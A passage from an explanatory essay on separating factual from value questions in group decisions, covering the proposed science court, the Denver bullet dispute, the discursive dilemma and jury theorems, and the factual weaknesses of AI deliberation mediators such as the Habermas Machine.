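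Critics attacked almost every part of the plan. Barry Casper, a physicist, argued that choosing which factual questions to put to the court depends on political and value judgments. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it had probably formed a firm opinion about it. Others thought that cross-examination rewards winning rather than finding the truth, or worried that the public would forget the qualifications in a ruling and treat it as final. Some compared the court to the Church's treatment of Galileo, a comparison Mazur thinks the name invited.

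Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, later worked out in detail how the court would handle substances that might cause cancer. If a chemical had been tested on rats, scientists on opposing sides might agree on how many rats developed tumours, though even that can be disputed, as it was with the dioxin slides. They would probably disagree about how dangerous the chemical is to people at much lower doses, because the answer depends on assumptions that the rat data don't settle. If the court could report only what everyone accepted, it would have to say there was no agreed evidence about low doses. A report with only the tumour counts would be useless to nearly everyone outside the field.

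Cranor also saw a problem of inductive risk. Researchers mainly try to avoid false alarms, while public health agencies mainly try to avoid missing hazards. A court that used the researchers' standard of proof would therefore prioritize avoiding false alarms without saying so.

Cranor allowed that cancer may be an unusually hard case, and that facts come apart from policy more easily in many other disputes.

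At first, the idea gained support despite the objections. More than 250 people attended a meeting about it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, where the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most celebrated critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977, according to Jurs, 28 scientific organisations supported one. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the new White House had other priorities. Kantrowitz, quoted by Field, said the idea stalled because elected officials had no interest in something that would limit their freedom to present the facts as they liked. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore instead attributed the failure to doubts about whether anyone could separate scientific issues from policy.

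The best chance to try out a science court came in Minnesota, where the governor suggested one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed on a procedure, and by the spring of 1978 the attempt had failed. Supporters said the dispute had already gone too far. Kantrowitz added that the mere threat of a science court had worked elsewhere by bringing people together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50.

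A ruling by a panel of scientists might not have calmed the dispute in Minnesota. Opponents of the power lines feared the electromagnetic fields, but they also objected to utilities using the law to force farmers to sell strips of land. A ruling on the fields could have left the farmers just as angry about the land.

### Rewriting claims until someone can test them

Mazur tested a smaller part of the procedure, the referee's job, on a similar dispute in New York State. He described the result in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a 1981 chapter adapted from a 1979 article he wrote with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker. His test is the closest human precedent for an AI mediator that rewrites people's claims until evidence can settle them.

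The referee's job is difficult because experts in a heated dispute tend to phrase their claims so that nobody can prove them wrong. One opponent of supersonic aircraft proposed that a science court examine whether a fleet would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make that claim true, although the figure makes it sound precise. The referee has to talk people out of such wording and can't force them to cooperate.

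Mazur wrote to six experts, asking them to help draw up a list of disputed facts. Becker and Marino, who worked at a Veterans Administration hospital in Syracuse, had testified against the lines. The other four had argued that the fields were not hazardous. Only Becker and Marino sent lists. The others mostly sent criticisms, which Mazur passed on.

Becker and Marino's first list made three claims, and most of the pro-line experts called it vague and untestable.

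| First list, in brief | Problem |
|---|---|
| Fields of this type can cause biological effects in people. | "Biological effects" covers almost anything, and refuting "can" means proving that no effect is possible. |
| The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects. | Nobody had said how probable "likely" is. |
| Nobody can show that these effects are harmless. | Refuting this means proving that no hazard exists. |

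The revised list was much more specific. Its claim was that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of the design set out in a 1974 planning application would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. Each came with example measurements, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A comparison of the two groups could now show that the claim was wrong.

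One pro-line expert still found the list "almost impossible to judge". He wanted it to state the field strength, the length of exposure and a complete list of measurements, because otherwise Becker and Marino could answer every negative result by naming something else to measure. Two others thought the list was specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment. In 1993 Mazur recalled that the pro-line scientists generally found the revision "much improved", a slightly more favorable summary than those replies support.

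The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. The two sides had spent three years in the same controversy with almost no direct contact. Becker and Marino believed one of the pro-line experts thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, and they had put the first claim on their list partly to answer him. The expert told Mazur that he had never held that view. A mediator could catch many such mistakes by asking people whether their opponents have described their views correctly.

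However, the revision left out a value judgment. The third claim was a poor factual hypothesis, but it suggested a reasonable position that the burden of proof should be on utilities to show that a line is safe before they build it. Mazur was trying to collect factual claims, so leaving this position out made sense. A mediator that did the same for a whole town should move such a claim to the list of value questions and show the author what it had moved. Otherwise, residents will find that their main objection is missing.

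Even the improved claims left open what evidence would settle them. Suppose the fields raised the rate of stress-related disease from 10% to 12%. A study of 200 exposed and 200 unexposed people, at the usual 5% significance level, would miss the increase about nine times in ten. The two sides need to agree on how large a study must be before anyone treats "no significant difference" as a refutation. Mazur recognised that a better list would specify the details of the study and its significance level.

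He never got that far, because the pro-line experts refused to debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, or that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur concluded that people who are already winning have little reason to risk a debate. He later reported the same pattern in every trial of a procedure like the science court: the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and the other side had to be urged.

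Mazur separated the factual questions from the value questions himself, and the experts mostly accepted his division as a way to word their disagreement, but not as a way to settle it. His co-authors on the account of the exchange were the two opponents of the power line and none of its supporters, although he says he acted independently of the opponents during the exchange.

Mazur went on to argue that separating factual questions from policy questions is easy in practice, despite philosophers' objections. His evidence includes hearings that Kantrowitz ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on leaked chemicals at Love Canal in New York and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. These went well, but they resembled university seminars. No decision depended on them, so participants had less reason to fight over how the questions were worded.

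The trials changed Mazur's mind about the judges. Once the two sides had compared their claims, they disagreed about few facts, and the existing data couldn't resolve the remaining disagreements, so a panel of judges would only have reported that it didn't know. Mazur therefore suggested dropping the judges and keeping the referee, who would publish one list of agreed facts and another of disputed ones.

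Field was less sure, because people who benefit from the status quo rarely bargain unless they might otherwise lose. A third party with the power to declare the evidence inadequate may therefore be essential. If the council promised to keep the main street open to traffic until both sides agreed on the facts, anyone who liked the traffic could keep it open by no longer answering the mediator's questions.

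### Which bullet should the police use?

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often left a person able to shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them.

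Hammond, the psychologist who complained about wasted expertise, studied the dispute with Leonard Adelman and published the results with him in 1976. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) retells the story. People were arguing for or against each bullet as a whole, which mixed up what a bullet does with what the city wanted it to do. Policymakers had ended up acting as amateur ballistics experts, while the ballistics experts had ended up making policy.

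Hammond and Adelman separated the value judgments from the factual ones. They learned from the policymakers which three criteria mattered in a bullet: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each criterion.

The ratings showed that a bullet could stop people more effectively without being more lethal, though both sides had argued as if the city had to trade one for the other. Stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrated.

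To combine the experts' ratings with the policymakers' priorities, Hammond and Adelman used a weighted sum:

$$S(b)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i(b)$$

Here *xᵢ(b)* is the experts' rating of bullet *b* on criterion *i*, where higher is better, and *wᵢ* is the weight the policymakers give that criterion. The bullet with the highest total wins. This splits the decision into factual ratings, weights and a final choice, each visible separately.

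The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested making them equal. The resulting bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the old one and was less of a threat to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than either the old bullet or the one the police had recommended. Hammond and Adelman reported that the city council and all the other parties accepted it and that the police adopted it.

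Giving equal weight to stopping effectiveness, injury and harm to bystanders was a value judgment, and the researchers made it. The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving each criterion a third of the weight came close to giving harm two-thirds and stopping effectiveness one-third.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding injury | Sparing bystanders | Total with three equal weights | Total if the two harms count as one |
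|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 |
| Chief's choice | 90 | 40 | 40 | 57 | 65 |
| Compromise | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The compromise is better than the old bullet on every criterion, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Whether it also ranks above the chief's choice depends on whether injury to the suspect and danger to bystanders count as one criterion or two. There may be good reasons to count them separately, since the city may owe different things to a suspect and a passer-by, but the policymakers should make that choice knowingly.

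Dawes was not very concerned about the choice of weights, partly because equal weights do surprisingly well at predicting things such as students' grades. If two traits are unrelated, an index that counts the first trait twice correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second twice. This is less reassuring for Denver, because no outcome can show that a city gave the right weight to bystanders in the way that grades can show whether a prediction was right. The result also seems to require that the traits are not negatively correlated. Dawes notes that for all but eight bullets, some other bullet was both better at stopping people and less harmful. Among those eight, a bullet that is better at stopping people must be more harmful, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

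The eight bullets also help explain why Denver succeeded. The factual ratings eliminated all the others before anyone had to agree on how much an officer's safety was worth compared with a bystander's. The city then had an option that gave each side some of what it wanted. Minnesota's farmers and utilities may not have had such an option, no matter how carefully anyone sorted their claims.

### Keeping the questions apart while people talk

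US federal regulators took up a version of the split in the 1980s. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by the US National Research Council, distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a hazard causes, from *risk management*, which chooses what to do about it in light of costs, law and politics. The council wanted agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct but did not want them put in separate organisations.

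The council also recognised that assessors often have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions that are partly policy choices, and it recommended written guidelines for making them. Cranor, citing the report, gives examples. How much should a study that finds harm count against one that finds none? What should an assessor conclude if the people studied were exposed to a chemical differently from the people at risk? With written guidelines, the answers still depend on values, but outsiders can see and challenge those values, and an assessor can't choose new assumptions for each chemical.

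The council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) put more emphasis on discussion between analysts and the people affected. It recommended that those people help decide what the analysts study, and that the findings then inform further discussion, which may raise new questions for the analysts. In the main street example, residents might ask for an estimate of injuries across the whole town. If the engineer then found that closing the street would send lorries past a nursing home, the residents could add noise there to the list of things to measure.

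A group can still keep factual and value questions distinct, but it may need to go back and forth between them. In Denver, that would have meant telling the policymakers that injury and harm to bystanders almost always rose together, and asking whether they still wanted each to count for a third.

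## Can voting on the parts give a different result from voting on the whole?

In Denver, a weighted sum combined the facts with the values. Most groups would vote instead. Once a mediator has split an issue into parts, the group can vote either on the parts or on the action itself. The two votes can give opposite results, even if every voter is consistent and nobody changes their mind.

### Three residents, three majorities

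Suppose the case for closing the main street rests on a factual premise, "Closure will cut asthma", and a value premise, "Less asthma is worth the lost trade". A nurse, a plumber and a librarian agree that the town should close the street if both premises hold and leave it open otherwise.

| Resident | Closure will cut asthma | Less asthma is worth the lost trade | Close the street |
|---|---|---|---|
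| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plumber | Yes | No | No |
| Librarian | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The plumber thinks closure would work but isn't worth the lost trade. The librarian is happy to give up some trade for healthier lungs but doubts that closure would help. Each premise wins a majority, but closure loses because only the nurse accepts both premises.

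Voting on the parts can give a different result from voting on the whole, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. For example, a majority of judges can find that a contract forbade something, and a majority can find that the defendant did it, but a majority can still find the defendant not liable. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described how this happens in courts in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

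In a *premise-based vote*, the group votes on each premise and the action follows logically from the results, so the street closes. In a *conclusion-based vote*, the group votes only on the action, so the street stays open. A two-way split ends in a conclusion-based vote. With a three-way split, the group answers enough questions to use either method, so somebody has to choose between them.

Voting on the parts can even overturn a unanimous view of the whole. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they could bear the loss of pay. Each employee says yes to a different two of the three questions, so every premise passes 2 to 1. A premise-based vote would therefore impose the pay sacrifice, even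 though all three employees oppose it because each rejects one premise.

The reverse can also happen. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, each of which a majority rejects. A mediator that required the group to agree on a reason would block a policy that everyone supported.

The problem also occurs in large groups. If 60% of a town accepts each premise, and residents' opinions on the two are independent, only 36% accept both, so both premises pass and closure fails. List shows that for two premises, if each voter independently accepts each one with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.71, the two procedures almost always give different results in a very large group. Real opinions are rarely so independent. People who want the street closed probably tend to accept both premises,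 which makes the conflict less common.

### When an adjudicator settles the facts

Now suppose the town asks a panel of lung specialists about asthma, and the panel rules that closing the street will reduce it. The residents vote only on the value premise, which passes 2 to 1, and the street closes. Whether most residents want the closure depends on the librarian.

| Librarian's response to the ruling | Direct vote on closure | Ruling plus vote on the value premise |
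|---|---|---|
| Accepts it and now backs closure | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Still thinks closure won't help | Fails 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 |

If the librarian accepts the ruling, the panel has changed the librarian's mind, and the council can tell the plumber that most residents want the closure. If not, the town has used the librarian's answer about values to justify a closure the librarian opposes. The council can then claim only that most residents think less asthma is worth the lost trade, and that the panel knows better than the librarian whether closure would help.

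That may be a good enough justification. An engineer can rule that a bridge can't carry lorries without a majority vote. But the council would have to show that the panel is reliable and that residents had good reason to let it make the final decision. List and Pettit discuss giving a person or a small body authority over a group's judgments, and suggest making that authority provisional, with a right of appeal if enough members object.

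The librarian might also think the panel is wrong but agree to abide by its ruling, as people do when they lose an election. This acceptance helps make the closure legitimate, but a mediator shouldn't report it as agreement about asthma. Or the librarian might accept the panel's estimate of a 60% chance that asthma will fall, but think 60% is too low to act on. The panel would then have overruled the librarian on how much certainty to require, which is partly a value question.

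### What the impossibility theorem rules out

It is tempting to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do everything a group might want here. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgments are *complete* (they accept each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (they never accept both) and *deductively closed* (they accept any proposition on the list that follows from others they accept). No procedure can guarantee group judgments with these same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

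- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the three residents shows why. Two of them support "Closure will cut asthma", two support "Less asthma is worth the lost trade", and two support "Those claims aren't both true". Because each statement has the same number of supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat all three alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both premises are true, which commits it to the premises it didn't accept. The argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so changing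 the quota to two-thirds doesn't help.

A group can escape by giving something up.

| What the town gives up | How it decides | Result for the street |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Residents talk until their views line up well enough for majority votes to be consistent | Depends on who changes their mind |
| Anonymity | One person's judgments count as the town's | Depends on the person |
| Systematicity | Premise-based vote | Closes |
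| Completeness | The town accepts only what more than two-thirds support | Nothing passes, so it stays open |

A conclusion-based vote also gives up completeness, since the group takes no position on the premises.

Weakening systematicity doesn't help a group much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later theorems cover groups that use different rules for different questions, as long as the group's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question. If the group must also respect unanimous judgments and always reach complete and consistent judgments, dictatorship is the only possible procedure for questions linked like these.

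These theorems concern yes-or-no judgments. Using probabilities instead wouldn't remove the difficulty, given Hylland and Zeckhauser's result about groups that pool beliefs and values separately.

Logic also doesn't determine which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. The town could vote yes on asthma and no on closure, then infer that less asthma isn't worth the lost trade, although two of the three residents think it is. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore control the result without changing anyone's answers.

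### Which vote is more likely to be right?

For factual questions, a group might choose the more accurate procedure. The usual starting point is a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, that probability is

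$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With *p* = 0.65, a majority of three voters is right about 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right more than 99% of the time.

The independence condition is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot isn't enough to make votes independent, because voters still share evidence and ways of thinking. If a thousand residents read the same mistaken AI summary, their votes are not independent checks on it.

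The theorem also doesn't settle whether to vote on the parts or the whole. Suppose closure will cut asthma only if traffic on the main street causes much of it and closure removes that traffic instead of moving it. Both conditions are true, and each resident has a 65% chance of being right about each. The chance of being right about both is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. In a large town, separate votes on the two conditions would almost certainly give the right answer, while a single vote on whether closure will cut asthma would almost certainly give the wrong one. List compares the single vote to a medical test that nearly always gives the same result whether or not the patient is ill.

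People sometimes judge the whole better than the parts. In List's example, a space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is free of serious faults. If 60% of the experts correctly believe that something is wrong, but they divide evenly over which of three components is to blame, each component passes by 80% to 20%. A premise-based vote would approve the shuttle. Residents might also be right that a traffic plan will fail while disagreeing about why.

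Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, distinguish being right from being right for the right reasons. In their model, where voters judge each premise independently, a premise-based vote is better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. But a conclusion-based vote can be right more often overall when voters are few and not very competent, and the premises are usually false. By their formulas, if three voters are each right 55% of the time about each of two premises, and each premise is true 20% of the time, the conclusion-based vote is right about 85% of the time and the premise-based vote about 78%. This is weak support for conclusion-based voting, since a committee that always said no would be right 96% of the time.

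### Can a majority be right about values?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer independent of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. "Closure will cut asthma" meets it. If "Less asthma is worth the lost trade" has no such answer, then nobody has a 65% chance of getting it right, and a larger majority shows only that more people hold that view. In that case, since closure depends on both premises, the theorem can't show that a premise-based vote gives the right answer about closure.

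Proceduralists think this is no great loss. On their view, a decision is right because the group reached it by a legitimate procedure. The vote on asthma versus trade matters because it gives each resident an equal say, and the result doesn't need to match an independently correct answer.

Epistemic democrats, who value democracy partly because it tends to reach good decisions, reply that this doesn't fit how people disagree. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that people who lose a vote often accept the procedure but still think the majority was mistaken, and not only about their own interests. If the plumber argues that the town is neglecting its duty to shopkeepers, this seems to claim more than "I was outvoted".

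But even if value questions have correct answers, Condorcet's theorem applies only if voters are more likely than not to find them. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. As with Denver's weights, no later outcome would show the town whether its voters are usually right. Residents who grew up with the same assumptions may also share moral blind spots.

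In a more modest version, each resident votes only on whether closure would be good for them. People can be mistaken about that, and a majority vote may reliably identify what is good for most residents. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this ignores how much each person has at stake. Sixty residents who gain a slightly quieter walk would outvote forty who lose their livelihoods.

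### Voting against what you believe

So far, everyone has answered honestly, but a premise-based vote gives the librarian a reason not to. The librarian can defeat the value premise and keep the street open by falsely denying that less asthma is worth the lost trade. The plumber can also keep it open by falsely denying that closure will cut asthma.

Dietrich and List show that whether people lie about the premises depends on what they care about. "Outcome-oriented" voters care only whether the group's final decision matches their own view. Under a premise-based vote, their best strategy is to accept every premise if they want the action and reject every premise if they don't. "Reason-oriented" voters care about the group's judgments on the premises, so they have no reason to lie about them. Conclusion-based voting gives neither kind of voter a reason to lie, because there is only one question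 and a false answer can only hurt their side.

If everyone cares only about the outcome and votes strategically, the two procedures give the same decision. The plumber and the librarian vote against both premises, so the street stays open. But the premise-based vote falsely records that most residents doubt closure would cut asthma and that most put trade first. A council that relied on this record for its next decision would be worse informed than one with no record.

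Letting a panel settle the factual premise doesn't remove the incentive to misreport one's views. Once the panel has ruled on asthma, the residents' vote on the value premise decides whether the street closes. A librarian who disagrees with the ruling can't vote on the facts, so the only way left to stop the closure is to misstate a value.

List suggests that open discussion might make people more honest, because others may catch them lying or because they start to think about the group's interests, but he treats this as an open question.

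### Which questions should a mediator put to a vote?

The mediator should settle which vote is binding before it collects any answers, because once it has them it could work out which result each procedure would produce. A mediator that can predict votes, as the Habermas Machine does when it runs simulated elections among its drafts, might be able to work this out before anyone has voted.

In an ordinary town decision, the binding vote should usually be on the action. The mediator can still ask about the premises, but it shouldn't derive the action from the answers. It should keep each person's answers together, because separate totals don't show how many people accept both premises. Residents could then learn that two-thirds of them accept each premise but only a third accept both, and discuss that before voting. If a panel rules on asthma, the mediator should ask residents again whether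 they want the closure, instead of assuming that everyone who accepted the value premise now wants it.

A binding premise-based vote makes more sense for a court, a licensing board or a grants committee, because these bodies have to apply published criteria and explain their decisions. If a committee has to say why it rejected an application, the applicant can challenge a particular premise, which is harder when the only record is that most members voted no. Even then, the committee should fix its criteria before it knows who has applied.

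When people support the same action for different reasons, as in the habitat example, the mediator should leave the reasons out of the binding vote. It can still publish them as reasons that different residents gave, without claiming that the town has adopted any of them.

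## What do AI mediators do with the factual claims in people's opinions?

The best-known AI mediators take in paragraphs that mix factual claims, values and proposals, and return a paragraph that mixes them too. Members then say whether they agree with that paragraph, instead of voting on separate premises, and the process doesn't require anyone to check whether the factual claims are true.

The most thoroughly tested AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

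### From five paragraphs to one

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually a position and a reason for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
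4. The machine combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same method picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises that statement. The machine drafts revisions, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

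The Schulze method counts how many people prefer each draft to each of the others. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of wins leading from one draft to another, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. Near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which is useful when one model writes all the drafts.

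The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. For each person, it gives every statement *s* a score *r(s)*, and the researchers fitted the scores so that

$$P(\text{person prefers } s \text{ to } t)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+e^{r(t)}}$$

If one draft scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that the person will prefer it is about 73%. The score therefore measures how much someone is likely to endorse a statement. The drafting model was trained on statements that participants had rated as high quality. A factual error would count against a statement only if participants noticed it and rated the statement lower because of it.

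### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs recruited from the same pool as everyone else. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length.

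Revising the statement in response to critiques also helped. In the three main experiments, which involved 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

People's own views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight points. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that mediation helped more than exposure to other views alone. If a group statement persuades people more than the opinions behind it, a false claim may also become more persuasive once it is in the statement, though the study didn't test this.

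The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts. These figures don't show whether people became better informed. Someone might have changed their mind about prisons because another member wrote movingly about prisoners' children or misstated the reoffending rate.

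### How a rumour becomes common ground

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 article that the machine can't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. In their 2026 paper, they confirm that they left out fact-checking on purpose.

Suppose five residents use the machine to discuss the main street. Four have heard that a neighbouring town permanently lost a third of its shop trade when it closed its high street. The fifth, an accountant, has seen the figures, which show that takings fell for three months and then recovered. The drafts include these three:

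| Draft | Rank given by the four | Rank given by the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Closure would cost our shops a third of their trade, so we should try it for one summer at most." | 1 | 3 |
| B. "We disagree about trade, so we should look at the neighbouring town's figures first." | 2 | 1 |
| C. "Trade will recover, so we should close the street." | 3 | 2 |

Draft A beats each of the others by four votes to one, so the rumour wins, as it would if the votes were three to two. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the Schulze method for letting even a slight majority override a minority, and calls for a rule that lets minorities avoid the statements they dislike most. Such a rule might help the accountant keep the rumour out, but it might equally help a stubborn believer keep the correct figures out, because it depends on what people dislike, whether or not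 it is true.

The accountant can still object at the critique stage, probably with some effect. In the experiments, people in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. A likely revision is "Some of us fear that shops would lose a third of their trade, while others expect it to recover." All five can endorse that, but it presents a question that one spreadsheet could answer as a difference of opinion, and a councillor who reads it won't learn that the spreadsheet exists.

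A group will not object if none of its members has seen the figures. If one resident in ten has seen them, a random group of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of those residents. A group of 50 would almost certainly include at least one, but that person's critique would be only one of 50.

The model can also add factual assumptions of its own. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a session about compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout. No participant had suggested this, and it is a reasonable compromise only if such measures work.

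The 2024 article says that other democratic processes have the same weakness. An ordinary vote does, but it doesn't produce a well-written paragraph that gives the rumour as the town's reason.

### Three ways to bring in facts

Tessler and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the information in a discussion, three of which would give the group a different judge of factual questions.

| Proposal | Adjudicator | What researchers have tested |
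|---|---|---|
| An AI "expert on tap" that answers members' questions, perhaps by searching the web | The AI system | Chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, one person at a time |
| Balanced material that somebody has vetted in advance, which the AI draws on | Whoever vets the material | Briefing materials in deliberative polls |
| A side discussion where members attach notes to each other's factual claims, and the machine selects notes with broad support | The members | Community Notes on X, and an AI tool that combines such notes |

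Tessler and colleagues report no trial of any of these proposals with the Habermas Machine.

Each of these methods would probably miss some false claims. The four residents won't ask an AI expert about something they already believe. Vetted material helps only if whoever prepared it expected the rumour about the neighbouring town. The side discussion has a more basic problem, because the four could vote down the accountant's note for the same reason they liked draft A. Community Notes tries to avoid this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, but five strangers who meet once have no record of disagreeing.

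The machine could instead list the factual claims in the opinions, check them, and show everyone the results before they write their critiques. The members could still reject the findings, but the accountant would no longer have to correct four people alone. The Habermas Machine's models are small and old by current standards, and today's models are much better at this kind of research. A test would also be fairly cheap. Researchers could add a checkable false claim to one member's opinion, run some groups with each remedy and some without, and count how often the claim reaches the final statement. (They would have to tell the participants afterwards.)

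### What drops out on the way to agreement

True claims can also get lost. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied discussions between language models with no people involved. The study is most relevant to systems such as *Habermolt* (2026), where AI representatives deliberate for their users.

The researchers used GPT-5 to break the background of each of 1,754 moral dilemmas and news stories into short factual statements. GPT-5 also marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change how somebody judged the issue. Each AI agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents then discussed the issue for three rounds.

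By the last round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model and the setup. Much of the loss came from the discussion. On the news stories, agents running on GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the critical facts when they all talked to each other, but only 19% when they went through three rounds without interacting. The agents tended to keep general claims and drop specific details. GPT-5 classified the remaining facts as giving a misleading picture of the issue in 58% of the news stories and 65% of the dilemmas.

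Instructing agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts. Mixing models from three companies helped more. On the news stories, those groups retained 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% in groups that mixed different OpenAI models. Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems keep a shared list of evidence beside the discussion, so that facts aren't lost when no agent repeats them.

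The Habermas Machine should lose fewer facts than these agents, because it still has the members' original opinions when it drafts a revision. This advantage would shrink in the larger version that Tessler and colleagues propose. They would seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, merge the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then merge the ten resulting statements. If a detail has a 70% chance of surviving each of the three steps, it has a 34% chance of reaching the final statement. Residents could at least find where the detail was dropped by reading the statements from each level.

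Asking people to rate AI summaries might not reveal such losses. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 4,500 people rate summaries of them. The raters judged how representative, informative and neutral each summary was, and whether they approved of it for policy. None of these ratings measures whether the facts are right, and readers are unlikely to notice that a detail is missing if they never saw it.

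An AI facilitator can also give some claims more weight than others. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide a real $7,200 among charities. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, though most groups came close to full agreement without it. It did change where some of the money went. A facilitator that followed a set of principles for good discussion cut the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and one that mainly summarised cut it by 3.8. In the transcripts, the facilitators appear to have often repeated unusual proposals, making them seem more legitimate, though the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. If repetition can make one person's guess about how to split a donation seem more legitimate, it could presumably do the same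 for a guess about lost trade.

### Do people trust the statement too much?

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg criticised the Habermas Machine study in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements and how its makers tuned the models.

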